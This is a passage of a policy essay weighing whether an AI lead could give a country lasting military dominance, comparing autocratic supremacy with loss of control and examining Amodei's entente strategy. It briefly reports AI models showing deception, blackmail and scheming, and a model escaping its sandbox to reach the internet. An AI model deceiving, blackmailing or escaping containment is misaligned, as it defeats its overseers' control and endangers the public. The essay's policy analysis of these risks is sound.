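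Different countries can be ahead in cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing and scientific discovery. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard wants anyone who claims a country leads to show that its advantage works outside a benchmark, is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will last beyond the next model release.

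Drones illustrate the problem. Before an army can use them, somebody has to design them, find the minerals, make the components, build and power the factories, train the engineers, organise units and transport everything to the war. Suppose an AI designs a far better drone in a week, but the factories need a year to make a million of them. The other side then has that year to steal the design or find a way to jam the drones.

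Amodei and Aschenbrenner would answer that AI can speed up these steps too. Amodei expects it to make drone production faster. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics quickly, after which robots would replace factory workers and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. But even an economy growing by 30% a year would take more than two and a half years to double. Software can improve much faster, so the physical side of military power would probably change more slowly than the models.

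Bauschard's objection applies less to a Chinese lead than to an American one. Aschenbrenner regards China as better at building giant infrastructure projects, so a Chinese lead in models would add to an existing industrial advantage, while an American lead would partly have to make up for an industrial weakness. The United States has the advantage in computing, however. Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centers as China, and China would need a great many computers to run millions of copies of a powerful model.

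Cyber operations support Amodei's argument better than drones do, because they need no minerals or factories and an attacker can copy a software weapon instantly. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Amodei thinks attack and defence in cyberspace may be fairly evenly matched technologically, but that this would not save a country whose opponent had the most powerful AI. However, a cyberattack can only paralyse a country, and the attacker would still need soldiers or robots to occupy it.

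### Nuclear weapons and other ways to offset a lead

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by threatening to retaliate if some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Amodei is "not totally sure" that deterrence would work against an adversary with powerful AI. The AI might find a way to locate and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches.

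Amodei also describes ways to defeat a country without disabling its nuclear weapons. An attacker might take it over through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to retaliate. Or the attacker might send a drone swarm and bet that the victim would rather surrender than start a nuclear war. He grants that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

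The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or a perfect defence against them. Such a strike is extremely complex, and the attacker can never test its plan in the real world. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, keep critical systems off every network, and develop other ways of delivering a warhead. Even a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

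Suppose a country has 200 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. There is therefore an 87% chance that at least one survives, and one warhead can destroy a city. But a cyberattack on the chain of command might disable every weapon at once, which makes it more worrying than a hunt for submarines.

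Fearon answers the fear of a disarming strike well, but the fear of gradual subversion less well. He himself counts mass subversion among the main dangers of AGI, though mostly as something individuals and small groups might attempt. Deterrence also protects only the nine countries with nuclear weapons and the allies they are willing to defend, and Taiwan, for example, has no nuclear weapons.

Rivals could also act before a lead became decisive. In another chapter of the collection, RAND's Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so leaders who wrongly believe that a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons may still attack first. They could also choose sabotage, assassination or cyberattacks, which are harder to trace than missiles. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American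 AI development if it thought that American companies were close to AGI. The possibility of such attacks makes lasting dominance less likely, but only by raising the risk of war.

Amodei also considers defences other than nuclear weapons. A country could build its own drones, improve its cyberdefence and perhaps find ways to immunise people against propaganda, but he says these defences will work only if the country has "comparably powerful AI". In effect, the success of countermeasures then depends on whether the leader's advantage keeps growing. If rivals stay a few months behind, as Chinese developers have done so far, they will have powerful AI to defend themselves with, and the comparison with mice will not apply.

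Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), propose that the United States prepare for a world in which nobody wins decisively. They think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Their model is the Cold War, when developments such as missile submarines made each side confident that it could "ride out" a surprise attack and still respond. Rather than trying to win the race or slow it down, they recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

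This is a partial answer to Amodei. Defenders only have to deter conquest, which doesn't require matching the leader's AI everywhere. Some precautions, such as dispersing data centres or keeping launch systems off the internet, don't require the best AI. These precautions can still fail, and Aschenbrenner points out that spies have infiltrated an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. Amodei is also right that nobody knows which defences would work against AI that does not yet exist.

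If Frelinger and Mueller are right, an American lead would also be less useful than Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope. China could use the same methods to withstand it, so the United States could protect itself but might not be able to force China to change.

### Uncontrollable AI and obedient weapons

The argument also depends on the leader's AI staying loyal, yet the same authors warn that nobody knows how to guarantee this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them is closer to "growing" something than to building it. But the essay also describes AI coordinating billions of drones on a dictator's behalf. Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of much smarter AI "an unsolved technical problem", yet he expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

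Bauschard calls this a contradiction. He writes that Amodei "imagines a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", in which AI transforms everything else but still obeys governments.

The best reply is that the essays describe misalignment and dominance as alternative outcomes. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies.

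This makes the essays consistent, but the two outcomes cannot both be very likely. If a leading country has a 60% chance of keeping control of its AI, its chance of achieving authoritarian supremacy is at most 60%, and probably much lower because the other premises must also be true. Evidence that AI is hard to control makes dominance by its owner less likely, so a reader persuaded by the chapter on misalignment should be somewhat less worried by the one on autocracy.

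However, one catastrophe could lead to the other if a regime conquered its neighbours with a drone army and later lost control of it. Drones that follow 99% of their orders might be reliable enough to win a war, but the regime would then have to keep them obedient for decades while improving them and relying on them more and more.

Bauschard asks why an owner would still control an AI so powerful that factories, minerals and alliances no longer matter. More capable AI makes military dominance more plausible, but it is also harder to control. The argument for lasting dominance holds only if the owner can still control an AI strong enough to defeat every rival.

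Such AI may be possible. Aschenbrenner thinks that alignment methods like today's will probably work on AI of roughly human ability, and he wants to use that AI to help align its successors. But he expects only about a year to pass before AI becomes so superhuman that these methods are probably inadequate. That leaves very little time to solve alignment or to build an army of drones.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

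The claim with the strongest support is that AI speeds up AI research, since METR measured an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. Whether this lengthens the leader's advantage is still conjecture. It is also well established that AI improves weapons and cyber operations, but there is no comparable evidence that an advantage of months would be enough to defeat a major power. The claim that rivals could not offset the lead is the weakest of the four when those rivals have nuclear weapons, and more plausible when they have neither a deterrent nor a protector. The authors' own evidence is a reason to doubt that any government could count on controlling its AI.

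The argument depends on all of these claims being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, and the premises were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 24%. The real figure could be higher or lower because the premises affect each other. A fast-growing lead, for example, would be harder to offset but would leave less time to make the AI safe. Even a much smaller chance of permanent world domination would justify serious precautions, though it would not justify treating every month of an American lead as decisive.

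A government could also do great harm with much less than lasting dominance. A lead of a few months in cyber operations might be enough to coerce a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons, even if it disappeared a year later.

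## How the essays weigh autocratic dominance against loss of control

A government deciding how much to risk to stay ahead of an autocracy has to compare how likely and how bad authoritarian supremacy and loss of control would be. Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all regard both outcomes as catastrophic. Altman has moved his emphasis from loss of control to autocracy and back. Aschenbrenner thinks a large enough lead protects against both. Amodei thinks guarding against one can make the other worse, and he doesn't say which he fears more.

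### Altman's shifting emphasis

In his February 2023 sentence, Altman gives the two dangers equal weight, saying that both "could" happen and would cause "grievous harm". In the rest of the essay, he returns to safety many times but never mentions autocracy again. In the text that OpenAI published, he promises to operate "as if these risks are existential" and calls for new alignment techniques as models grow more powerful. He also thinks the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe if it were slower. He expects AGI developers will have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, but he does not discuss what should happen if one of them works for an autocracy and refuses.

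Altman came closer to connecting the two dangers in *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with his fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argue that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. If they are right, the surest protection against misaligned AI would require some of the same surveillance powers as a global tyranny.

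In his July 2024 op-ed, Altman instead gave more weight to autocratic dominance than to loss of control. Losey's *The Future of AI* (2024) quotes the choice he offers: either the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits around the world, or movements and nations that don't share their values use AI "to cement and expand their power". The day before publication, he told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win here" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, Axios, 2024).

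Altman's op-ed barely discusses misalignment. He suggests linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building, but he treats safety as a consequence of winning, writing that nobody will be able to minimise AI's risks unless the democratic vision prevails. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, wrote the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that the op-ed "falls short". The group later wrote in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that Altman's agenda contained no concrete safety proposals. That is slightly unfair, since he did suggest linking the institutes, but he proposed nothing that would stop an American company from releasing an AI it could not control.

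Such a release would be a third option, though Altman wrote that there was none. An AI that nobody controls is neither democratic nor authoritarian, and an American company could build one while the United States was winning the race. Altman's two options also leave out a world in which several powers have strong AI and none dominates.

Altman also describes the authoritarian danger more mildly in the op-ed than he did in 2023. In a passage reproduced by OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, he predicts that authoritarian regimes with a lead would force foreign companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons. Governments already do all of these things, and they fall far short of the "decisive superintelligence lead" of his earlier essay. He was addressing politicians and newspaper readers, who may have found spying and hacking more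 believable than superintelligence.

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman contrasts authoritarian control with individual freedom rather than with an American-led coalition. He favours giving people more control over AI than they have had over earlier technology, including through more open-source releases, and accepts that this will involve trade-offs with safety. "The other likely path" he can see is authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. He still expects some unpopular limits for AGI safety, but he uses the fear of autocracy to argue for fewer. This reasoning has a weakness, because authoritarian governments can download open-source models as easily as dissidents can.

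Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that developers should first solve alignment and then prevent any person, company or country from having too much of the superintelligence. That order would be sensible if they had plenty of time, but it gives them no guidance if a rival is about to overtake them while alignment remains unsolved, which is the case that worries Amodei and Aschenbrenner most.

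### Altman's statements of 2026

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman addressed the danger of obedient AI, which solving alignment would not remove. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that nobody yet knew how to think about "superintelligence being aligned with dictators in totalitarian countries".

In the same speech, Altman offered a different trade-off from the one in Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's essays. He said that sharing control of AI means accepting that some things will go wrong, in exchange for avoiding one thing going "mega wrong", meaning "cemented totalitarian control". This is a good argument if the things that go wrong are limited, like a fraud or a failed product, but it is much weaker if one of them might be a superintelligence that escapes, since that disaster could be as large and permanent as the tyranny. Altman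 did say that the world urgently needs safeguards, and perhaps an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

By April, the choice Altman described no longer included autocrats. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before it goes further.

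This change suits Altman commercially. He repeated his worry about a few powerful companies on a podcast in August, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that he is believed to have meant Amodei, his main competitor. The worry may still be correct, and Amodei shares it.

The term "concentration of power" can blur the distinction between a few people taking over a democratic country and a geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways AI could go badly, has separate entries for these two risks and for loss of control. An American lead might prevent the geopolitical shift, but it would not stop a takeover inside the United States, and could make one worse by giving the people who carried it out the strongest AI in the world.

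From September, Altman again named loss of control and concentrated power together. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he warned of both and supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. On 18 November he told The New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*.

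Altman took his strongest position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where he and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI had paused training in September after one of its models escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet.

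This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 op-ed. If OpenAI and its American competitors gave up superintelligence while a Chinese company carried on, the result would be the authoritarian future that Altman had urged Americans to prevent. He says every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment, but a democracy could safely rely on that commitment only if Chinese labs made it too. He and Brockman also acknowledge in the post that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which makes a universal commitment less likely.

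### Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead helps with both

In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on superalignment, Aschenbrenner argues that controlling AI much smarter than humans is a solvable problem, but that developers could easily fail if AI improved from human level to far beyond it within a year. In the next chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", he turns to autocratic dominance and argues that a close race with China would make such a failure more likely. He thinks the United States would rush through recursive self-improvement with no margin for safety if China were only two months behind, whereas a two-year lead would leave time to get difficult decisions right.

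In Aschenbrenner's account, losing the lead is bad because China might win, or the United States might win so hastily that it loses control of its own AI. He is more optimistic than Amodei about the two risks because he thinks building a large lead would reduce both.

But a country can build a lead in two ways. It can slow its rival down by keeping its algorithms secret and denying the rival chips, without rushing its own work. Or it can develop AI faster, which means taking the risk that the lead is supposed to reduce. Aschenbrenner's argument is convincing for secrecy and chip controls, but it supports speed only if the country later slows down and uses the time it has gained.

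It also depends on his optimism about alignment. If alignment takes ten years to solve, a two-year lead mostly determines which country loses control of its AI first. Someone who shared his forecasts of AI progress but thought alignment much harder could accept nearly everything in the chapter about China and still reject his conclusion.

### Amodei's five risks

Amodei gives the most detailed account of how the dangers fit together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he has his imaginary national security adviser worry about five things:

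- **Autonomy risks.** The AI has dangerous aims of its own. This is the category that includes misalignment and loss of control.
- **Misuse for destruction.** Terrorists or disturbed individuals use AI to kill people, most worryingly with biological weapons.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator, a government or a company uses AI to dominate others.
- **Economic disruption.** AI causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
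- **Indirect effects.** Very rapid change destabilises society in ways that are hard to foresee.

He directly compares only two of these. He says people should worry about the seizure of power "likely substantially more so" than about destruction by individuals and small groups, even though he thinks a biological attack could kill millions. He does not rank the seizure of power against autonomy risks. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, which suggests that he considers some form of tyranny more likely than misalignment. But several of his examples of misalignment end in human extinction. A model might decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate all the other players.

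He also asked for different amounts of evidence before acting on each risk. In January 2026 he wanted legislation on autonomy risks to begin by requiring companies to publish what they knew about their models' behaviour, with stricter rules only if stronger evidence emerged. But he wanted an immediate end to sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centers to the Chinese Communist Party to guard against autocracy. He was cautious about regulation because it imposes costs on companies that don't believe in the danger and might be right. But a chip ban also imposes costs on companies, and the totalitarian future it is meant to prevent is as much a forecast as an AI takeover is. A better defence of the ban is that it could reduce both risks by giving democracies more time to work on safety.

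Several chapters of Amodei's essay start by setting the earlier problems aside. Before he discusses terrorism, for example, he asks the reader to suppose that AI does what humans want. This makes each danger easier to understand, but it postpones the question of how the dangers interact until the end of the essay, where he admits that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead".

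Amodei describes two more conflicts of this kind. Democracies could turn the weapons they build against autocracies on their own citizens, and an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Autocracy is therefore both a danger to prevent and a possible result of preventing other dangers. This makes his pairing more complicated than Altman's sentence or Aschenbrenner's two chapters, because a democracy that worried only about China could become autocratic even if it won the race.

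### Whether the two outcomes are equally bad

None of the three authors compares the two outcomes systematically. Amodei comes closest to equating them when he argues that people once worried about Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union taking over the world, so they should also worry about a far more capable "AI country". Under either outcome, people would live under a power they could not resist and that did not share their values. The outcomes could still differ greatly in how many people die, whether anyone can reverse them, and what kind of future remains.

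The worst form of loss of control would kill everyone, about eight billion people, and no tyrant has come close to that. Caplan points out in *The totalitarian threat* that even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, three quarters of the people were still alive after three years. But loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction. The botnet that Amodei fears might do enormous economic damage and kill relatively few people. A dictatorship could also be deadlier than those of the past, because a ruler with robotic workers and soldiers would no longer need most of the population, and a war for global supremacy could involve nuclear weapons.

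Extinction is also the only outcome that is certain to be permanent. Dictatorships have ended through revolution, defeat in war, the death of the dictator and reform from above. AI might prevent a revolution or a defeat, but a human ruler could still have a change of heart or leave power to someone milder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how a regime could prevent such changes by assigning AI to preserve its founders' goals. A dictator would have to choose to do this, and not every dictator would trust AI enough. A tyranny that collapsed after forty years would be terrible, but humanity could recover from it.

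For people who care most about the long-term future, the quality of what remains matters more than the number of immediate deaths. Extinction and an inescapable dystopia are both existential catastrophes by Ord's definition, but they may destroy different amounts of humanity's potential. Suppose a free and flourishing future is worth 100 points and extinction zero. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects were healthy and rich but unfree might be worth 40. It would lose 60 of the 100 points, which makes it 60% as bad as extinction. Someone who valued freedom more might give it only 10 points, which would make it 90% as bad.

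Some readers of Aschenbrenner's essays doubt that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party censors, spies on and imprisons people to stay in power, and that a government made completely secure by superintelligence would no longer need to. AI might also create so much wealth that the rulers could keep an immense share and still leave everyone else far better off than today. On this view, building superintelligence safely matters more than who builds it.

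This argument has some merit, especially the point about wealth. But the governments Caplan studied were brutal mainly because they wanted to remake their subjects, and security would give such a government more freedom to do so. A ruler might also want revenge on old enemies, or enjoy being obeyed. Even if the first ruler were generous, people would have no way to hold the next one to the same policy. The possibility of a benevolent dictator is a reason to think supremacy would be less bad on average, but it is a poor reason to accept it.

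Caplan also raises the opposite possibility, that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The dead do not suffer, whereas a regime that kept billions of people in terror for millions of years could cause more misery than all of history so far. On the scale above, such a future would be worth less than zero, and if it were worth minus 50 points, it would be one and a half times as bad as extinction.

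A misaligned AI could in theory create a future like that too, but the possibility probably counts more against autocracy. An AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to keep people alive and miserable, whereas human rulers have often wanted to punish, humiliate or convert their enemies. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely an extremely cruel regime is compared with a merely oppressive one, and there is very little evidence about that.

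A reasonable person could therefore judge supremacy to be half as bad as loss of control, equally bad, or worse. Neither my criteria nor the essays settle the question.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The choice between speed and caution can depend on this judgement. Suppose democracies can develop AI slowly or fast, and all the probabilities are known. In this invented example, going slowly carries a 5% chance of loss of control and a 20% chance of authoritarian supremacy, while going fast carries a 15% chance of loss of control and a 5% chance of authoritarian supremacy. At most one of the two catastrophes can happen, and speed makes no other difference.

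Going fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of loss of control and removes 15 points from the risk of supremacy. Let loss of control have a badness of 1 and supremacy a badness of *s*. The expected badness is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is:

- Slow: 0.05 + 0.20*s*
- Fast: 0.15 + 0.05*s*

Going fast is better when 0.15 + 0.05*s* is less than 0.05 + 0.20*s*, so *s* must be greater than 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds. Someone who thinks the outcomes are equally bad should go fast, because that lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%. Someone who thinks supremacy is half as bad as loss of control should go slowly.

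If loss of control means extinction, a permanent dictatorship passes this threshold when its future is worth less than about 33 points on the scale from 0 to 100, because it is then more than two thirds as bad as extinction. The healthy, rich and unfree world would be a reason to go slowly if it were worth 40 points and a reason to go fast if it were worth 10. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about policy because they value freedom differently.

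The probabilities matter just as much. The table gives the chance of loss of control first and the chance of supremacy second.

| Assumption | Slow | Fast | Fast is better if supremacy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5%, 20% | 15%, 5% | more than 2/3 as bad |
| Speed is more dangerous | 5%, 20% | 25%, 5% | more than 1 1/3 times as bad |
| A lead is less decisive | 5%, 8% | 15%, 3% | more than twice as bad |
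| Half of winning autocracies lose control of their AI | 15%, 10% | 17.5%, 2.5% | more than 1/3 as bad |
| The same, and democracies' AI is twice as likely to escape | 20%, 10% | 32.5%, 2.5% | more than 1 2/3 times as bad |
| An agreement makes going slowly safer | 4%, 4% | 15%, 5% | never |

If going fast raises the chance of loss of control from 15% to 25%, it is worth doing only if supremacy is more than one and a third times as bad as loss of control. If loss of control means extinction, supremacy would have to be worse than extinction. A 10% chance of loss of control would lower the threshold to one third. Nobody can estimate such risks to within ten or fifteen percentage points, so a calculation that allows for this error might not favour either speed.

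The case for speed also weakens if a lead is less decisive than Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear. If rivals can protect themselves with nuclear weapons and slightly older AI, going slowly is less likely to end in authoritarian supremacy. If the risk of supremacy is 8% at the slow pace and 3% at the fast one, speed lowers that risk by only 5 percentage points while still raising the risk of losing control of AI by 10.

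An autocracy that wins the race may lose control of its own AI. Suppose this happens half the time. If democracies go slowly, the 20% chance of an autocratic victory becomes a 10% chance of supremacy and an extra 10% chance of loss of control, which raises the chance of loss of control to 15%. If they go fast, the 5% chance splits the same way. Speed then adds only 2.5 points to the risk of loss of control and removes 7.5 points of supremacy, so the threshold falls to one third. This is an argument for staying ahead, because an autocratic victory doesn't protect anyone from misaligned AI.

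However, democracies would probably have trouble with alignment too. Amodei writes that AI companies broadly share their training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". If escape is common in autocracies partly because the problem is hard, democracies should also expect to fail more often. If their risks double to 10% at the slow pace and 30% at the fast one, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 5/3. The danger of a careless autocracy is therefore a reason for speed only if democracies would be much more careful even while hurrying.

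If democracies and autocracies agreed to slow down and could check on each other, the risk of each catastrophe might fall to 4%. Both risks would be lower than if they went fast, so slowing down would be better regardless of whether someone thought tyranny or extinction was worse.

The agreement might fail. Suppose that if it does, democracies face the original risks of going slowly, 5% and 20%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, trying for an agreement is still better than going fast as long as the chance of success is at least 30%. At 30%, the total risk is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 25%, or 19.9%, just below the 20% risk of going fast. If democracies could detect cheating early and speed up again, they could accept a lower chance of success.

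In January 2026 Amodei described himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI and saw no meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop. He thought countries might still agree on preventing biological attacks, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The same reasoning applies to misaligned AI, which would endanger dictators too.

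## The entente strategy and its premises

If a lead in AI could let an autocracy dominate the world, democracies have a reason to hold that lead themselves. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei proposed a way to do this that he called the "entente strategy", after the diplomatic term for an understanding between friendly states. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI, use it to protect its members from autocracies, and share the benefits of AI to win over other countries.

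### From a temporary lead to an "eternal 1991"

Amodei describes six things that the coalition would do, roughly in this order:

1. Secure the supply chain for AI, so that nobody can cut its members off from chips or the machines that make them.
2. Scale quickly, by training larger models on more and more computing power.
3. Block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
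4. Use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick.
5. Offer the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to a growing group of countries that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy.
6. Isolate its worst adversaries until they are better off taking the same bargain, which means giving up the competition with democracies in return for the benefits.

The benefits offered to countries that join the coalition could be very large. Amodei hopes that AI will help eradicate diseases such as malaria, raise crop yields and improve economic policy in poor countries. His "dream scenario" is that developing economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's output per person would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level today. He warns that this will not happen by default, and he is less confident about growth than about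 medicine. But if even half of these gains came about, a government outside the coalition would have to justify its choice to its people while neighbouring countries grew richer.

Amodei calls the offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share its civilian uses, such as electricity and medicine. The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspected nuclear sites to check that nobody was diverting material to weapons. The programme won the United States goodwill, but it also helped some countries toward a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

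AI would be harder to share safely than nuclear power. Turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes years of work that inspectors have a chance of noticing. But a powerful model that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a pathogen, so a coalition that handed over the model could be handing over a weapon. The coalition could instead keep the model in its own data centers and let other countries send requests to it, as AI companies do with their customers. But then it could cut off a country's access overnight, and a government whose hospitals and ministries ran on the coalition's AI would find it hard to refuse the coalition's demands.

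If all this works, Amodei thinks democracies may be able to make their superiority last, which "could optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the democracies without a serious rival. Around the same time, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had permanently won the contest between systems of government. Amodei acknowledges that this permanent victory has not happened yet.

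An eternal 1991 is a much bigger goal than the "temporary" advantage the strategy starts with. Amodei expects much of the progress from one to the other to come through ideas. He thinks democracies could use their AI to open channels of information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block, and to give dissidents expert help. His example is Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on people's minds. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that is better at this than Popović. He expects a long struggle with no guarantee of victory.

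*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) classes the entente as a strategy of dominance, alongside plans to forcibly stop every other AI programme, but notes that Amodei's coalition would rely on diplomatic pressure. That difference is important, but a coalition strong enough to secure an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, would have an advantage that its rivals could hardly ever overcome. This is close to lock-in between states. Amodei would reply that people inside a democratic order can still vote their governments out, and the strategy depends on that being true.

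### The RAND paper behind the name

Amodei took the name from RAND, the American policy research organisation. He writes in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". In September 2026, almost two years after the essay was published, the paper was still listed as forthcoming in the footnote, and RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title.

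The closest published work, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024), came out two months after Amodei's essay. It urges the United States to work with its allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". According to the Hoover Institution, which published the report, one of the four authors is Jason Matheny, then RAND's president. Amodei thanks both Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for comments on his June 2026 essay, so they evidently share an interest in the subject, but that does not make the Hoover report the missing paper.

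The plan is also more defensive than Amodei's. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to assess what hostile states and terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and what a misaligned model could do by itself, then prepare countermeasures. They leave aside military uses of AI and take no position on whether AGI is near. Their coalition would start as a small circle of countries that are "ready, willing, and able". They would surround it with a group of suppliers, then a network of government AI safety institutes, and finally an organisation serving the wider world.

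RAND has also published other strategies. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six model strategies, and Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops. RAND says its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions, and its researchers recommend very different things, so the entente is best read as Amodei's strategy.

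### How the strategy follows from the fear

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. They must avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians", and they should prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Military superiority is meant to prevent conquest, and someone who feared only conquest could end the strategy there. But it would not free anyone in China, so Amodei also relies on the offer to share AI's benefits and on the free flow of information.

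The fear also explains why he accepts the strategy's drawbacks. Denying chips to China reduces American companies' sales, and scaling quickly leaves less time to make AI safe. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the result a "suicide race" because he expects humans to build AGI before they know how to control it. Preventing a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might justify both drawbacks, though stopping China from making better chatbots would not. Accepting them for that reason makes sense only if a lead in AI would be decisive and the coalition could use its own lead as planned.

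### Coalitions proposed by Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei

Four months before Amodei, Aschenbrenner proposed an alliance of democracies in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which the US government takes charge of building superintelligence. Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner expects the state to absorb the leading AI labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, though he does not mean literal nationalisation. *AGI as National Security*, a set of reading notes on his series, compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed. The labs would merge "voluntarily", and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

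Aschenbrenner would model the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner also wants a wider regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, much like the exchange in Amodei's carrot.

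The Quebec Agreement is a worrying model for America's partners. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally that put its best researchers and chips into an American superintelligence project would want more than a promise from the current president.

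Altman's 2024 op-ed also called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, but the ties between them would be largely commercial. He wanted better security at AI companies, many more data centers, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set international norms. His plan did not include achieving military superiority. It would commit the coalition's members to less than Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's would, but he said less about what the coalition would do if China ignored it.

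*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, expands his earlier two paragraphs on the entente into something closer to terms of membership. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety tests, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once, and align their medical rules to approve AI-designed drugs faster. They would also defend one another, share intelligence, and together produce enough drones and cyberdefences. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

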